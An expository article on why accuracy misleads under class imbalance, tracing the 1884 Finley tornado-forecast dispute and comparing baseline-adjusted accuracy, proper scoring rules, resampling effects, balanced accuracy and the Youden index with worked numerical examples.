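# Accuracy under class imbalance and its alternatives: balanced accuracy, the Youden index, Cohen's kappa and the diagnostic odds ratio

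## How always answering no can beat a working classifier

A binary classifier is any rule that sorts cases into two classes, such as a medical test that separates the ill from the healthy or a forecast of whether there will be a tornado. Its accuracy is the share of all cases it gets right. Accuracy is a poor guide under class imbalance, when one class is far rarer than the other. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a rule that calls everybody healthy is right 99% of the time. A real test that finds most of the ill patients but raises some false alarms can easily score lower.

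The rule that calls everybody healthy is a trivial classifier, meaning it ignores its input and gives every case the same answer. Nobody would choose it over the real test, so the problem is with accuracy as a measure. One remedy is to compare a classifier's accuracy with that of the best trivial classifier. Others replace accuracy with another measure computed from the same counts: balanced accuracy (or the closely related Youden index), Cohen's kappa, or the diagnostic odds ratio. These measures can rank two classifiers differently, and people have argued over them, or early versions of them, since a US Army sergeant published his tornado forecasts in 1884.

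### Finley's forecasts

John Park Finley had run a tornado project for the Army's Signal Service since 1882, as Beh recounts in *Looking Into the i of the Storm* (2024). From March to May 1884 he issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. According to Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, he worked from the morning and afternoon weather maps and marked each district as favorable or unfavorable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. A "favorable" forecast came true if at least one funnel-shaped cloud passed within the district in that time. Finley himself warned that his 800 or so reporting stations could not cover the ground, so some of his apparent false alarms may have been tornadoes that nobody reported. The counts, taken at face value, are these:

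| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

This two-by-two table is called a confusion matrix. Its cells count the true positives (TP), here the 28 tornadoes Finley forecast; the false positives (FP), his 72 false alarms; the false negatives (FN), the 23 tornadoes he missed; and the true negatives (TN), the 2,680 quiet periods he correctly called quiet. "Positive" means the class we want to detect.

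Prevalence, usually written π, is the share of cases that are truly positive, here 51 of 2,803, or 1.8%. Accuracy is (TP + TN)/n, where n is the number of cases. Finley was right 2,708 times, so his accuracy was 96.6%.

Sensitivity, also called recall or the true positive rate, is the share of actual positives that the classifier finds, TP/(TP + FN). Finley correctly forecast 28 of 51 tornadoes, a sensitivity of 54.9%. Specificity is the share of actual negatives that get a "no", TN/(TN + FP). Finley's was 97.4%, and the remaining 2.6% is the false positive rate.

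The predictive values group cases by forecast instead. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of predicted positives that are truly positive, TP/(TP + FP). A tornado followed 28 of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, so his PPV was 28%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of predicted negatives that are truly negative, TN/(TN + FN). Finley's NPV was 99.1%. Sensitivity and PPV have the same numerator, the 28 hits, and differ only in the denominator.

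Finley's forecasts had skill. A tornado followed 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts, so districts where he forecast a tornado were about 33 times as likely to have one as the others.

Two months after Finley's paper appeared, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal. Halbert (2021), in *Library Series*, reprints the opening, in which Gilbert praises the work and then points to a "fallacy" in it. Finley had counted his successes at predicting a rare event together with his successes at predicting a common one, as if both were equally hard. A forecaster who always answered "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 of 2,803 occasions, or 98.2%, compared with Finley's 96.6%.

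Gilbert added that the empty forecast wins in each of the periods Finley had published. This is almost true. Murphy reproduces Finley's counts by month and by length of forecast, and the score for always answering no follows from them:

| Period | Hits (TP) | False alarms (FP) | Misses (FN) | Finley's accuracy | Always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, 8-hour | 6 | 37 | 7 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
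| April, 8-hour | 11 | 14 | 3 | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| May, 8-hour | 8 | 2 | 6 | 98.6% | 97.5% |
| May, 16-hour | 3 | 19 | 7 | 95.2% | 98.1% |

Gilbert is right when the results are grouped by month, since the two May rows together give Finley 96.9% accuracy, against 97.8% for always forecasting no tornado. But in the eight-hour forecasts for May, Finley is more accurate than that constant forecast by a full percentage point. That is also the only row in which his hits outnumber his false alarms.

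### Why the rare class barely counts

The number of true positives is the number of actual positives times sensitivity, and the number of true negatives is the number of actual negatives times specificity. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity.

Accuracy is therefore a weighted mean of sensitivity and specificity, with prevalence as the weight on sensitivity. For Finley it comes to 0.018 × 0.549 + 0.982 × 0.974, or about 0.010 + 0.956. The purpose of his forecasts was to predict tornadoes, but his success at this contributed only about 1 percentage point of his 96.6% accuracy and could have contributed at most 1.8. Even if he had caught all 51 tornadoes with the same 72 false alarms, his accuracy would have been 97.4%, still below the 98.2% from always answering no. At this prevalence, one point of specificity raises accuracy as much as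 54 points of sensitivity.

Always answering no has a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of one, so its accuracy is 1 − π, which rises as the positive class gets rarer. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, compare this with a constructed example of a classifier whose sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90% while prevalence falls from one half to one in a thousand. The classifier's accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, because more of the cases are negatives, which it classifies more accurately. The accuracy of always answering no rises from 50% to 99.9%. The two accuracies are equal when one case in nine, about 11%, is positive. At any lower prevalence, always answering no is more accurate than the classifier, even though the classifier finds four out of five positives.

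### The exact condition

Always answering no is right on every actual negative, which makes TN + FP correct answers. The real classifier has TP + TN. Subtracting one from the other, and dividing by the number of cases, leaves

accuracy of the classifier − accuracy of "always no" = (TP − FP)/n.

A classifier beats "always no" on accuracy if and only if its true positives outnumber its false positives. Because PPV is TP/(TP + FP), this is the same as a PPV above one half. Finley had 28 true positives and 72 false positives, so his accuracy was 44/2,803, or 1.6 percentage points, lower than that of "always no".

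Misses and true negatives do not affect which classifier has the higher accuracy. The trivial classifier misses the same cases, and true negatives affect the comparison only through n. If Finley's record had included another thousand winter days correctly forecast as tornado-free, both scores would have been higher and the gap between them narrower, but their order would have been the same.

Finley also made the condition hard to meet by warning so often. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page from an Australian weather research centre, reports that he forecast roughly twice as many tornadoes as occurred. With 100 warnings, he needed at least 51 hits to be more accurate than always forecasting no tornado, and since there were only 51 tornadoes, he would have had to catch every one.

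The condition has a second form that separates the classifier from the population. TP exceeds FP when

sensitivity / false positive rate > (1 − π)/π.

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the classifier flags a positive case than a negative one. The right side depends only on how rare the positives are. Finley's likelihood ratio was 21, which is high, but at his prevalence he needed 54. With the same sensitivity and specificity, he would have been more accurate than always answering no anywhere that tornadoes struck in more than about 4.5% of forecast periods.

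*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same inequality to the tools that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit a violent offense before trial. The required likelihood ratio is 19 at a prevalence of 5%, 49 at 2% and 99 at 1%. Arrests for violent felonies before trial run at 2% to 5% in most jurisdictions, and by Pollanen's reading of the published evaluations, the tools reach a ratio of about 2 to 6. In Broward County, Florida, where the outcome is much more common at 17.3%, COMPAS, one of the best-known tools, has an estimated ratio of 4.3 and would need 4.8. Pollanen's subject is what a "high risk" label means when it is wrong more often than right, but the same arithmetic implies that flagging nobody would be more accurate than using any of these tools at those rates.

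Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight, which few courts or weather services would do, so the higher accuracy of always answering no isn't necessarily a reason to flag nobody.

When the positive class is the common one, the trivial classifier to beat is "always yes". To have higher accuracy than "always yes", a classifier must have more true negatives than false negatives, which is equivalent to an NPV above one half. A classifier that beats both "always yes" and "always no" has both predictive values above one half.

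### Moving the threshold

Finley gave yes-or-no forecasts, but most modern classifiers produce a score and answer yes when it exceeds a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positives but raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), random guessing gives the diagonal, a useful classifier lies above it, and a perfect one reaches the top left corner. "Always no" sits at the bottom left, where both rates are zero, and "always yes" at the top right. Finley's forecasts give a single point, with a false positive rate of 2.6% and a sensitivity of 54.9%.

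The same set of scores can give higher or lower accuracy than always answering no, depending on the threshold. Baygin and colleagues provide artificial scores for 2,000 cases, 200 of them positive, so always answering no is 90% accurate. The accuracies below follow from their counts.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Hits | False alarms | PPV | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
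| 0.568 | 78.0% | 3.7% | 156 | 67 | 70.0% | 94.5% |
| 0.500 | 82.0% | 6.0% | 164 | 108 | 60.3% | 92.8% |
| 0.415 | 89.0% | 9.8% | 178 | 176 | 50.3% | 90.1% |
| 0.353 | 92.0% | 13.3% | 184 | 239 | 43.5% | 87.3% |
| 0.280 | 95.0% | 19.3% | 190 | 348 | 35.3% | 82.1% |

Accuracy exceeds 90% exactly when PPV exceeds one half. Each step down the table finds more of the positives but lowers accuracy, because most of the cases that the lower threshold adds are negative. Going from 0.500 to 0.415 adds 14 true positives and 68 false positives.

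Predicting "yes" for a group of cases raises accuracy only if more than half of them are positive. If a classifier can't find such a group, its most accurate threshold is one that no case reaches, so it always answers no. *The Accuracy Paradox* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of six broad enzyme classes a case belongs to. At the default threshold of 0.5, it always answered no for the sixth class, which had a prevalence of 15.10%, giving an accuracy of 84.90% and a sensitivity of zero. Its scores for that class were still slightly informative, because the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one, was 0.59, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For the second class, with a prevalence of 80.09%, the model always answered yes and had an accuracy of 80.09%. Its average accuracy over all six classes was 77.16%, less than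 one point above the 76.35% from choosing the better of "always yes" and "always no" for each class.

### Finley's result in 2026

A cough detector that Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested in *SECURE-AI* gave results much like those of the tornado forecasts. On 2,000 short sound clips, 40 of them coughs, the detector was 97.2% accurate, while a rule that never reported a cough would have been 98% accurate. The detector found 32 of the 40 coughs (80%) and raised 48 false alarms, a PPV of 40%.

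Solkhan and colleagues' second collection is larger and noisier, with 24,322 recordings, of which 22.2% are coughs. The detector's PPV was 50.6%, just over one half, and its accuracy was 78.2%, just over the 77.8% for never reporting a cough. They then rescaled the detector's confidence and reset its threshold, which in effect made it stricter. On the half of the recordings held back for testing, PPV rose to 59.9% and accuracy, calculated from their counts, rose to 82.9%. But sensitivity fell from 82.8% to 70.2%, so the stricter detector misses far more coughs. They would probably accept this trade, since they argue that in health monitoring a false cough does more harm than a missed one, but the rise in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the trade is worthwhile.

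In *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers*, Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026) use a standard set of heart recordings in which each beat is either normal or one of three kinds of abnormal beat. Normal beats make up 89.81% of the test set, so calling every beat normal achieves an accuracy of 89.81%. As with two classes, a model does better only if the abnormal beats it classifies correctly outnumber the normal beats it labels abnormal.

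Mommen and colleagues' best model reaches 94.41% accuracy. They also list an earlier model, a support vector machine, at 81.00%, almost nine points below always answering "normal", which finds no abnormal beats. But the earlier model does better than their best one on the two most important kinds of abnormal beat. When they add up sensitivity and PPV for both kinds, for a possible total of 4, the 81.00% model gets 2.83 and the 94.41% model gets 2.69.

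Accuracy can still be useful when classes are imbalanced. In *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026), about 18% of the test pixels show cultivated land, so labelling everything uncultivated would give an accuracy of about 82%. The model's accuracy is 93.75%. Its PPV for cultivated land is 80.9%, well above one half, and it detects 86.2% of the cultivated pixels. The prevalence is not far below that in the noisy cough recordings, and the two results differ because of the number of false alarms per hit.

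### What the dispute of 1884 to 1888 left behind

Gilbert and the others who answered Finley wanted a better number, and within four years they had invented several. Gilbert's first idea was to leave out the true negatives altogether and divide the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or observed. His second also took away the hits that a forecaster would get by luck, which he estimated from the number of warnings and the number of tornadoes (about two, in Finley's case). The logician C. S. Peirce replied in *Science* that November with what is now the Youden index, and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle followed with a squared correlation in 1885 and with the two-class form of Cohen's kappa in 1888. Finley's forecasts, at 0.966 on accuracy, fare very differently on these:

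| Measure | Finley's value | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert 1884, hits over hits, misses and false alarms | 0.228 | threat score, critical success index |
| Gilbert 1884, the same with lucky hits removed | 0.216 | Gilbert skill score, equitable threat score |
| Peirce 1884 | 0.523 | true skill statistic, Youden index |
| Doolittle 1885 | 0.142 | coefficient of determination |
| Doolittle 1888 | 0.355 | Heidke skill score, Cohen's kappa |

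Most of the later names come from people who did not know the earlier work. Murphy found that meteorologists reinvented Gilbert's first ratio in 1949 and again in 1975, and that Doolittle proposed the Heidke skill score almost 40 years before Heidke. Beh places the whole group 15 to 20 years ahead of Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, whom statisticians usually credit with the analysis of such tables.

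In *Verification of Tornado Predictions* (1887), Hazen objected that the new scores counted a tornado five miles over a district line twice against the forecaster, once as a false alarm and once as a miss. Scoring like Gilbert's gave Finley 15% for June 1885, and Hazen's partial credit for near misses raised this to 49%. Hazen also thought the critics had the wrong prevalence in mind, because Finley issued warnings on days when the weather maps looked dangerous, and on perhaps 50 such days a year a tornado somewhere is quite likely. This is a fair point about difficulty, but it doesn't help Finley's accuracy against always answering no, because leaving out quiet days would still leave him with 72 false alarms and only 28 hits.

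Doolittle traced Finley's error to "averaging the percentages of verification of heterogeneous classes of predictions", which he said produces nothing of value. The weighted mean supports him, since it replaces the 54.9% and the 97.4% with a single figure very close to the second. In 1889, H. H. Clayton offered a more practical test. He argued that forecasts begin to have value only where they succeed more often than a person could by stating well-known facts about the local climate.

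## The case for accuracy with a baseline

Clayton's test suggests that accuracy may be a sound measure if it is read against a baseline. On this view, the only thing wrong with Finley's 96.6% was that he reported it without the 98.2% that anyone could have scored by always forecasting no tornado.

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) defines a classifier's expected cost as the average cost of its answers, given a cost for each kind of error. If false positives and false negatives each cost one unit and correct answers cost nothing, the expected cost is (FP + FN)/n, which is the error rate, or one minus accuracy. So when the two errors are equally bad, ranking classifiers by accuracy is the same as ranking them by expected cost, however rare the positive class is.

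Finley made 95 errors: 72 false alarms and 23 misses. Always forecasting "no tornado" would have produced 51 errors, all misses. If a false alarm did as much harm as a missed tornado, the Signal Service would have done better with that forecast. DaL, a contributor to the statistics forum Cross Validated, likewise advises always predicting the more common class when both kinds of error are equally harmful. People who object to this policy for tornadoes are objecting to the assumption of equal harm.

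### Putting the baseline into the score

Ferrer, Scharenborg and Bäckström (2024), in *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems*, advise researchers to report a reference value, the best score a system could get without using the inputs. People still leave it out. The biostatistician Frank Harrell, in *Damage Caused by Classification Accuracy and Other Discontinuous Improper Accuracy Scoring Rules*, complains about machine learning work that reached an accuracy of 0.97 on data where always predicting the more common outcome would have scored 0.98.

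A single number can combine the two:

baseline-adjusted score = (accuracy − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

The baseline is the accuracy of the better trivial classifier. A perfect classifier scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. When the positive class is the rare one, the formula reduces to (TP − FP)/(TP + FN), so Finley gets (28 − 72)/51 = −44/51, or −0.86. Dividing his 95 errors by the baseline's 51 gives 1.86, and subtracting that from 1 gives the same score. Ferrer calls this ratio the normalized expected cost and allows for unequal costs in it. If the ratio is above 1, giving every case the same answer would be better than using the system.

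The adjusted score shows large differences between results whose accuracies are close. Finley's eight-hour forecasts were 94.3% accurate in March and 98.2% accurate in April, but their adjusted scores are −2.38 and −0.21. Only the eight-hour forecasts for May have a positive score, 0.43. The cough detector that was 97.2% accurate on short clips scores −0.40. On the noisier recordings it scores 0.02, and 0.23 after its developers made it stricter. The scale has no fixed lower limit, and a forecaster who predicted a tornado in every district would have scored −53 on Finley's data.

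The proportion of positives in a test set may differ from the proportion in the data the classifier will be used on. Ferrer proposes keeping the error rates measured within each class and weighting them by the prevalence expected in use. If tornadoes struck in 10% of forecast periods and Finley kept the same sensitivity and specificity, his accuracy would be 93.1% against a baseline of 90%, which gives an adjusted score of 0.31.

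### The cut-off at one half

Harrell and other statisticians go further and locate the fault in the earlier step where a probability becomes a yes or a no. Machine Learning Times, a trade site, notes that a threshold of 0.5 maximizes accuracy if the probabilities are calibrated, since answering yes raises accuracy only where more than half of the cases are positive. Calibrated means, for example, that about 30% of the cases given a probability of 30% turn out positive.

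When positives are rare, even a good model gives few cases a predicted probability of 0.5 or more. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, simulated data in which 1% of patients had the event and the predictors were moderately informative. At a threshold of 0.5, their models had a median sensitivity of 0% and a median specificity of 100%. The models could distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, but the cut-off discarded that information. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's warnings, so somebody who applied a cut-off of 0.5 would never have issued one, though people in a district with a 28% chance of a tornado would surely want to know.

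Harrell (2017), in *Classification vs. Prediction*, calls classification a premature decision. Whoever sets the cut-off also decides how much each kind of error matters, on behalf of users who may weigh the errors differently. He wants the weather service to give him a probability of rain so that he can decide for himself whether to carry an umbrella. There may also be more than two actions to choose from, since a doctor who sees a middling probability of disease can order another test.

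His alternative is to score the probabilities. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so it is infinite if something occurs that the forecaster gave zero probability. Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. Accuracy lacks this property. At a threshold of 0.5, predictions of 51% and 99% count the same, while a tiny move across the threshold changes whether the case counts as correct.

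Accuracy can mislead people who use it to build a model. Harrell simulated 400 people, 57% of whom had the outcome, with true probabilities that depended strongly on age and sex. A likelihood ratio test and the area under the ROC curve both showed that age and sex mattered. Yet the model using only age had the highest accuracy, and predicting the outcome for everybody was 57.3% accurate, only slightly less than the model using only sex.

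Finley's tornado forecasts beat a constant baseline once they are converted to probabilities. Treated as certainties, 1 for "tornado" and 0 for "no tornado", they have a Brier score equal to their error rate, 0.034, against 0.018 for a forecast of zero everywhere. Replacing each "tornado" with 28% and each "no tornado" with 0.9%, the rates at which tornadoes followed, lowers the Brier score to 0.0153. This is 14% better than the 0.0179 from forecasting the overall rate of 1.8% everywhere, and log loss is 25% better than for the same baseline. The true gain is probably a little smaller, because the probabilities are scored on the same record they were estimated from. The 14% is also Doolittle's squared correlation of 1885, because the two are mathematically the same for a forecast that takes only two values.

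Probability scores also need a baseline. In *What's the measure to assess the binary classification accuracy for imbalanced data?*, a Cross Validated discussion, Harrell recommends the Brier score at any prevalence, and a commenter objects that very rare events should hardly affect an average. The objection is partly right. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) point out that when 2% of patients have events, predicting zero risk for everybody gives a Brier score of 0.02. Their best models also scored 0.02, so to two decimals the Brier score does not distinguish a useful model from this baseline.

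### What resampling does to the probabilities

When a classifier labels every case negative, many practitioners change the training data instead of the cut-off. Random undersampling discards cases from the common class until the two classes are equal in number. Random oversampling duplicates cases from the rare class, and SMOTE creates synthetic ones by interpolating between real ones. Half of the training cases are then positive. In the simplest case, this multiplies the odds the model assigns to the positive class by (1 − π)/π, where π is the prevalence. At a prevalence of 1% this factor is 99, so a patient whose true risk is 1% gets an estimate of 50%, and one whose true risk is 10% gets 92%.

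Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found almost exactly this in simulations of 24 scenarios, each run 2,000 times. They varied the sample size, the number of predictors and the share of patients with the event, and fitted logistic regression models with and without resampling. They measured how far the estimated log odds were off on average, where zero is right and a negative value means that the estimates are too high. When 1% of patients had the event, the resampled models were at −4.5 or lower. Balancing the classes would be expected to give about −4.6, because it multiplies the odds by 99 and the logarithm of 99 is 4.6. Models trained on the original data stayed between −0.05 and 0.03. Resampling did not systematically improve the area under the ROC curve.

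In a study of 3,369 women with ovarian tumors, 20% of which were malignant, an ordinary logistic model with a cut-off of 0.5 found 31% of the malignant tumors, with a specificity of 96%. Either resampling the data or lowering the cut-off to the prevalence raised sensitivity to between 69% and 75% and reduced specificity to between 74% and 78%. Unlike resampling, lowering the cut-off did not distort the predicted probabilities.

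Later work extends this beyond logistic regression. Carriero and colleagues simulated 18 scenarios with 2,000 data sets each, and compared 30 combinations of learning algorithm and resampling method. In every scenario, models trained without correcting for imbalance were at least as well calibrated as the corrected ones. With events in 2% of patients, the uncorrected models had median Brier scores of 0.02, compared with 0.17 to 0.22 after undersampling. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) used ten real clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients, and invited the developers of several published models to retrain them with only the class balance changed. Rebalancing lowered the area under the curve by 0.002 to 0.01, depending on the method, and raised the Brier score by 0.029 to 0.080.

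Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, takes a milder view, at least of SMOTE. Across five public data sets and two kinds of tree model, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies was 0.052 without resampling, 0.061 after SMOTE and 0.186 after undersampling. On a data set with 70 negatives per positive, undersampling raised the gap from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this to the small training set that undersampling left, about 50 cases, because a balanced random sample of the same size did equally badly. But drawing a balanced sample is undersampling, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a small sample from that of a distorted prevalence.

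Researchers disagree about whether recalibration, a correction fitted afterwards to the predicted probabilities, repairs the damage. With recalibration, Liu reduced the error after SMOTE to 0.021, below that of the untreated models. Carriero and colleagues found that their correction often failed. Their correction only shifted all the log odds by a constant, while Liu's methods could also stretch or compress them, which may explain part of the difference. However, Liu did not recalibrate the untreated models, and the recalibrated SMOTE models ranked cases slightly worse than the untreated ones, so it is hard to see what SMOTE added.

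Resampling does help some models. Elor and Averbuch-Elor (2022), in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?*, compared seven classifiers on 73 data sets. Resampling improved the area under the curve for weaker methods such as decision trees, but not for XGBoost and CatBoost, two strong tree-based methods. At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, it improved the F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, for every classifier. Once they tuned the cut-off, it helped only a simple neural network and a support vector machine, which gave no probabilities to apply a cut-off to. For strong models, resampling seems to be mostly a roundabout way of moving the cut-off.

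### Where accuracy is enough

On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, the baseline is 50%, so a classifier can't score well by ignoring the input. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue against accuracy in general but accept it for pairwise comparisons, where a judge picks the better of two answers. Each pair has one better and one worse answer, so the labels are balanced as long as the order is shuffled. If the better answer always came first, a judge that always picked the first would be right every time.

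Harrell accepts forced choices where the signal is strong and the right answer is not a matter of chance, as in recognizing printed letters, and where the outcome occurs in roughly 30% to 70% of cases.

### Where the defence fails

The defence depends on both kinds of error being equally serious, which is uncommon. DaL gives the standard medical example that failing to diagnose a fatal disease is much worse than sending a healthy person for more tests. In the ovarian tumor data, every model that found 69% or more of the malignant tumors was less accurate than calling every tumor benign, which would have been right for 79% of the women in the test set. Choosing by the baseline-adjusted score would mean rejecting all of these models in favor of the one that missed more than two thirds of the cancers.

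The approach can still be used when costs are unequal, since Ferrer's expected cost takes any pair of costs and has its own baseline. But then somebody has to choose the costs, and the measure is no longer accuracy. When the costs aren't known in advance, Ferrer and colleagues recommend scoring probabilities, which each user can later turn into decisions using their own costs.

The baseline also helps little when two classifiers both fall below it. Collot and colleagues compare two AI judges, classifiers that decide whether a language model's response breaks a safety rule, on 1,000 responses, 83 of which are violations. Judge A finds 63 of the violations and raises 133 false alarms, while judge B finds 47 and raises 69. Their accuracies are 84.7% and 89.5%, both below the 91.7% of a judge that never reports a violation. The adjusted scores are −0.84 for A and −0.27 for B.

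Both scores are negative, so at equal costs the right choice is to use neither judge. Anyone who still wants to use one must think that a missed violation is worse than a false alarm. In that case the score is based on the wrong costs, and B's lead doesn't show that it is the better judge. B scores higher largely because it flags less and so comes closer to never flagging anything. If the developers threw away 70% of A's flags at random, A's score would rise to about −0.25, slightly above B's, although A would not have become a better judge.

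Predicted probabilities can't be used to compare classifiers when only the four counts are available. Finley never gave a probability with his warnings, and human raters usually just answer yes or no. Comparing such forecasts or raters, or the two judges as Collot and colleagues report them, requires a measure that works on yes-or-no answers and does not reward a classifier for always answering no.

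## The case for balanced accuracy and the Youden index

Balanced accuracy is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. A classifier that labels every case negative has a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5 however rare the positives are. Labeling every case positive also scores 0.5, and so does guessing, since a classifier that labels a random 30% of cases positive has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. Balanced accuracy weights the two rates equally, whereas ordinary accuracy weights them by prevalence, so balanced accuracy is the accuracy the classifier would have if half of the cases were positive.

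The Youden index, written J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or equivalently sensitivity minus the false positive rate. It is balanced accuracy on another scale:

J = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1.

Balanced accuracy and J therefore always rank classifiers in the same order. Every trivial classifier has a J of 0 and a perfect one has a J of 1. If J is negative, the classifier would do better with its answers reversed. Finley's sensitivity of 54.9% and specificity of 97.4% give a balanced accuracy of 0.761 and a J of 0.523.

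Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy because readers are used to a scale from 0 to 1 and common software libraries compute it. But the familiar scale can mislead. A balanced accuracy of 0.55 is barely better than guessing and corresponds to a J of 0.10, yet it sounds more than halfway to perfect.

A forecaster can't raise J by hedging, that is, by withdrawing warnings at random. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, imagines that Finley had tossed a coin after each tornado warning and withdrawn the warning on tails. His accuracy would have risen from 96.6% to 97.4%, but his J would have fallen from 0.523 to 0.261. Random withdrawal cuts sensitivity and the false positive rate by the same proportion, so J falls by that proportion too. Randomly discarding 70% of judge A's flags lifted its baseline-adjusted accuracy just above judge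 B's, but it would cut judge A's J from 0.61 to 0.18.

### Peirce's infallible forecaster

Peirce arrived at J in *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*, his two-page note of 1884, by asking how much of a forecaster's record could have come from somebody who knew the future. As Murphy reconstructs the argument, Peirce supposed that an infallible forecaster made a share i of the forecasts and that somebody guessing at random made the rest. Let the guesser forecast a tornado with probability q, whatever the weather. When a tornado is on its way, the infallible forecaster always warns and the guesser warns with probability q, so

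sensitivity = i + (1 − i) × q.

When no tornado is coming, only the guesser gives warnings, so

false positive rate = (1 − i) × q.

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the guessing term and leaves i = sensitivity − false positive rate, which is J.

For Finley, i is 0.523 and q is about 5.5%. A mixture with those values reproduces his table exactly. The infallible forecaster accounts for 26.7 of the 28 hits, and the guesser accounts for the other 1.3 and all 72 false alarms.

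Finley did not know the future half of the time, and other stories fit his table equally well. *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification* (Ebert and Milne, 2022) recounts Doolittle's reply, which replaces the prophet with a djinn who makes some of the predictions come true, while another djinn produces the rest of the weather at random. The same algebra then gives PPV + NPV − 1, which is 0.271 for Finley. Doolittle complained that Peirce's measure gives very little importance to whether predictions come true, and he was right about that. If Finley had raised 144 false alarms instead of 72, his PPV would have fallen from 28% to 16%, but his J only from 0.523 to 0.497.

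Ebert and Milne defend Peirce's measure because forecasters try to fit their forecasts to the weather, not the weather to their forecasts, so a measure of skill should take the number of tornadoes as given and ask how close the forecaster came to the best possible record. Finley's 100 warnings would have produced 1.8 hits by chance, so he had 26.2 more hits than chance. A perfect forecaster would have issued 51 warnings and had 50.1 more hits than chance. Dividing 26.2 by 50.1 gives 0.523 again.

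This is a good reason to prefer Peirce's mixture to Doolittle's as a measure of skill. But J doesn't help a person who hears a warning and wants to know how likely a tornado is, because it hardly depends on that probability.

### Youden's index for medical tests

The statistician W. J. Youden came to the same number from medicine. In *Index for rating diagnostic tests* (1950), he wanted an objective way to rate imperfect tests and to decide whether two tests really differ in how well they separate the ill from the healthy. Linn and Grunau (2006) explain in *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* that he began with the net gain in each group. Among the ill, this is the share the test finds minus the share it misses. Among the healthy, it is the share the test clears minus the share it wrongly flags. J is the average of the two gains. For Finley, the gains are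 (28 − 23)/51, or 0.10, for tornadoes and (2,680 − 72)/2,752, or 0.95, for quiet periods, so J is 0.52. A plain average assumes that the two groups matter equally.

Grunau and Linn (2018), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, show that if one positive and one negative case are picked at random, J is the chance that the classifier gets both right minus the chance that it gets both wrong. For Finley's forecasts, that is 53.5% minus 1.2%. Balanced accuracy is the chance of identifying the positive case in such a pair from the classifier's answers, with a coin toss when both answers are the same. For Finley's forecasts, it is 76.1%. For a classifier that only answers yes or no, this chance is also the area under the ROC curve.

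On the ROC plot, J is the vertical distance between the classifier's point and the diagonal for guessing. A guesser with Finley's false positive rate of 2.6% would also have a sensitivity of 2.6%, and Finley's J is the gap between that and his own sensitivity of 54.9%.

### Choosing a threshold

A classifier that produces scores has a different J at each threshold, and many researchers choose the threshold where J is highest. Some statisticians, including Shan (2015) in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, define the Youden index of a test as this maximum.

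With calibrated probabilities, the Youden index J is highest when the classifier labels every case whose probability exceeds the prevalence as positive, whereas accuracy is highest with a cut-off of one half. This is because lowering the threshold to take in another group of cases raises J if the group contains a larger share of all the positives than of all the negatives, which happens whenever positives are more common in the group than in the whole population.

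The artificial scores of Baygin and colleagues show how far apart the two can be:

| Threshold | Accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|
| 0.568 | 94.5% | 0.743 |
| 0.500 | 92.8% | 0.760 |
| 0.415 | 90.1% | 0.792 |
| 0.353 | 87.3% | 0.787 |
| 0.280 | 82.1% | 0.757 |

Of these five thresholds, the highest gives the best accuracy and 0.415 gives the best J. Using 0.415 instead of the highest threshold yields 22 more true positives and 109 more false positives. In the ovarian tumor data, where 20% of the women had malignant tumors, a cut-off of 0.5 gave a J of 0.27. Lowering the cut-off to the prevalence raised J to at least 0.43.

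Ebert and Milne recommend that avalanche forecasters choose their thresholds by J. One common method finds the past days most similar to today and warns if at least k of them had an avalanche. In Swiss data, accuracy reaches 90% once k is four or more, but it rises with k only because the forecaster warns less often, which also means that more avalanches occur without a warning.

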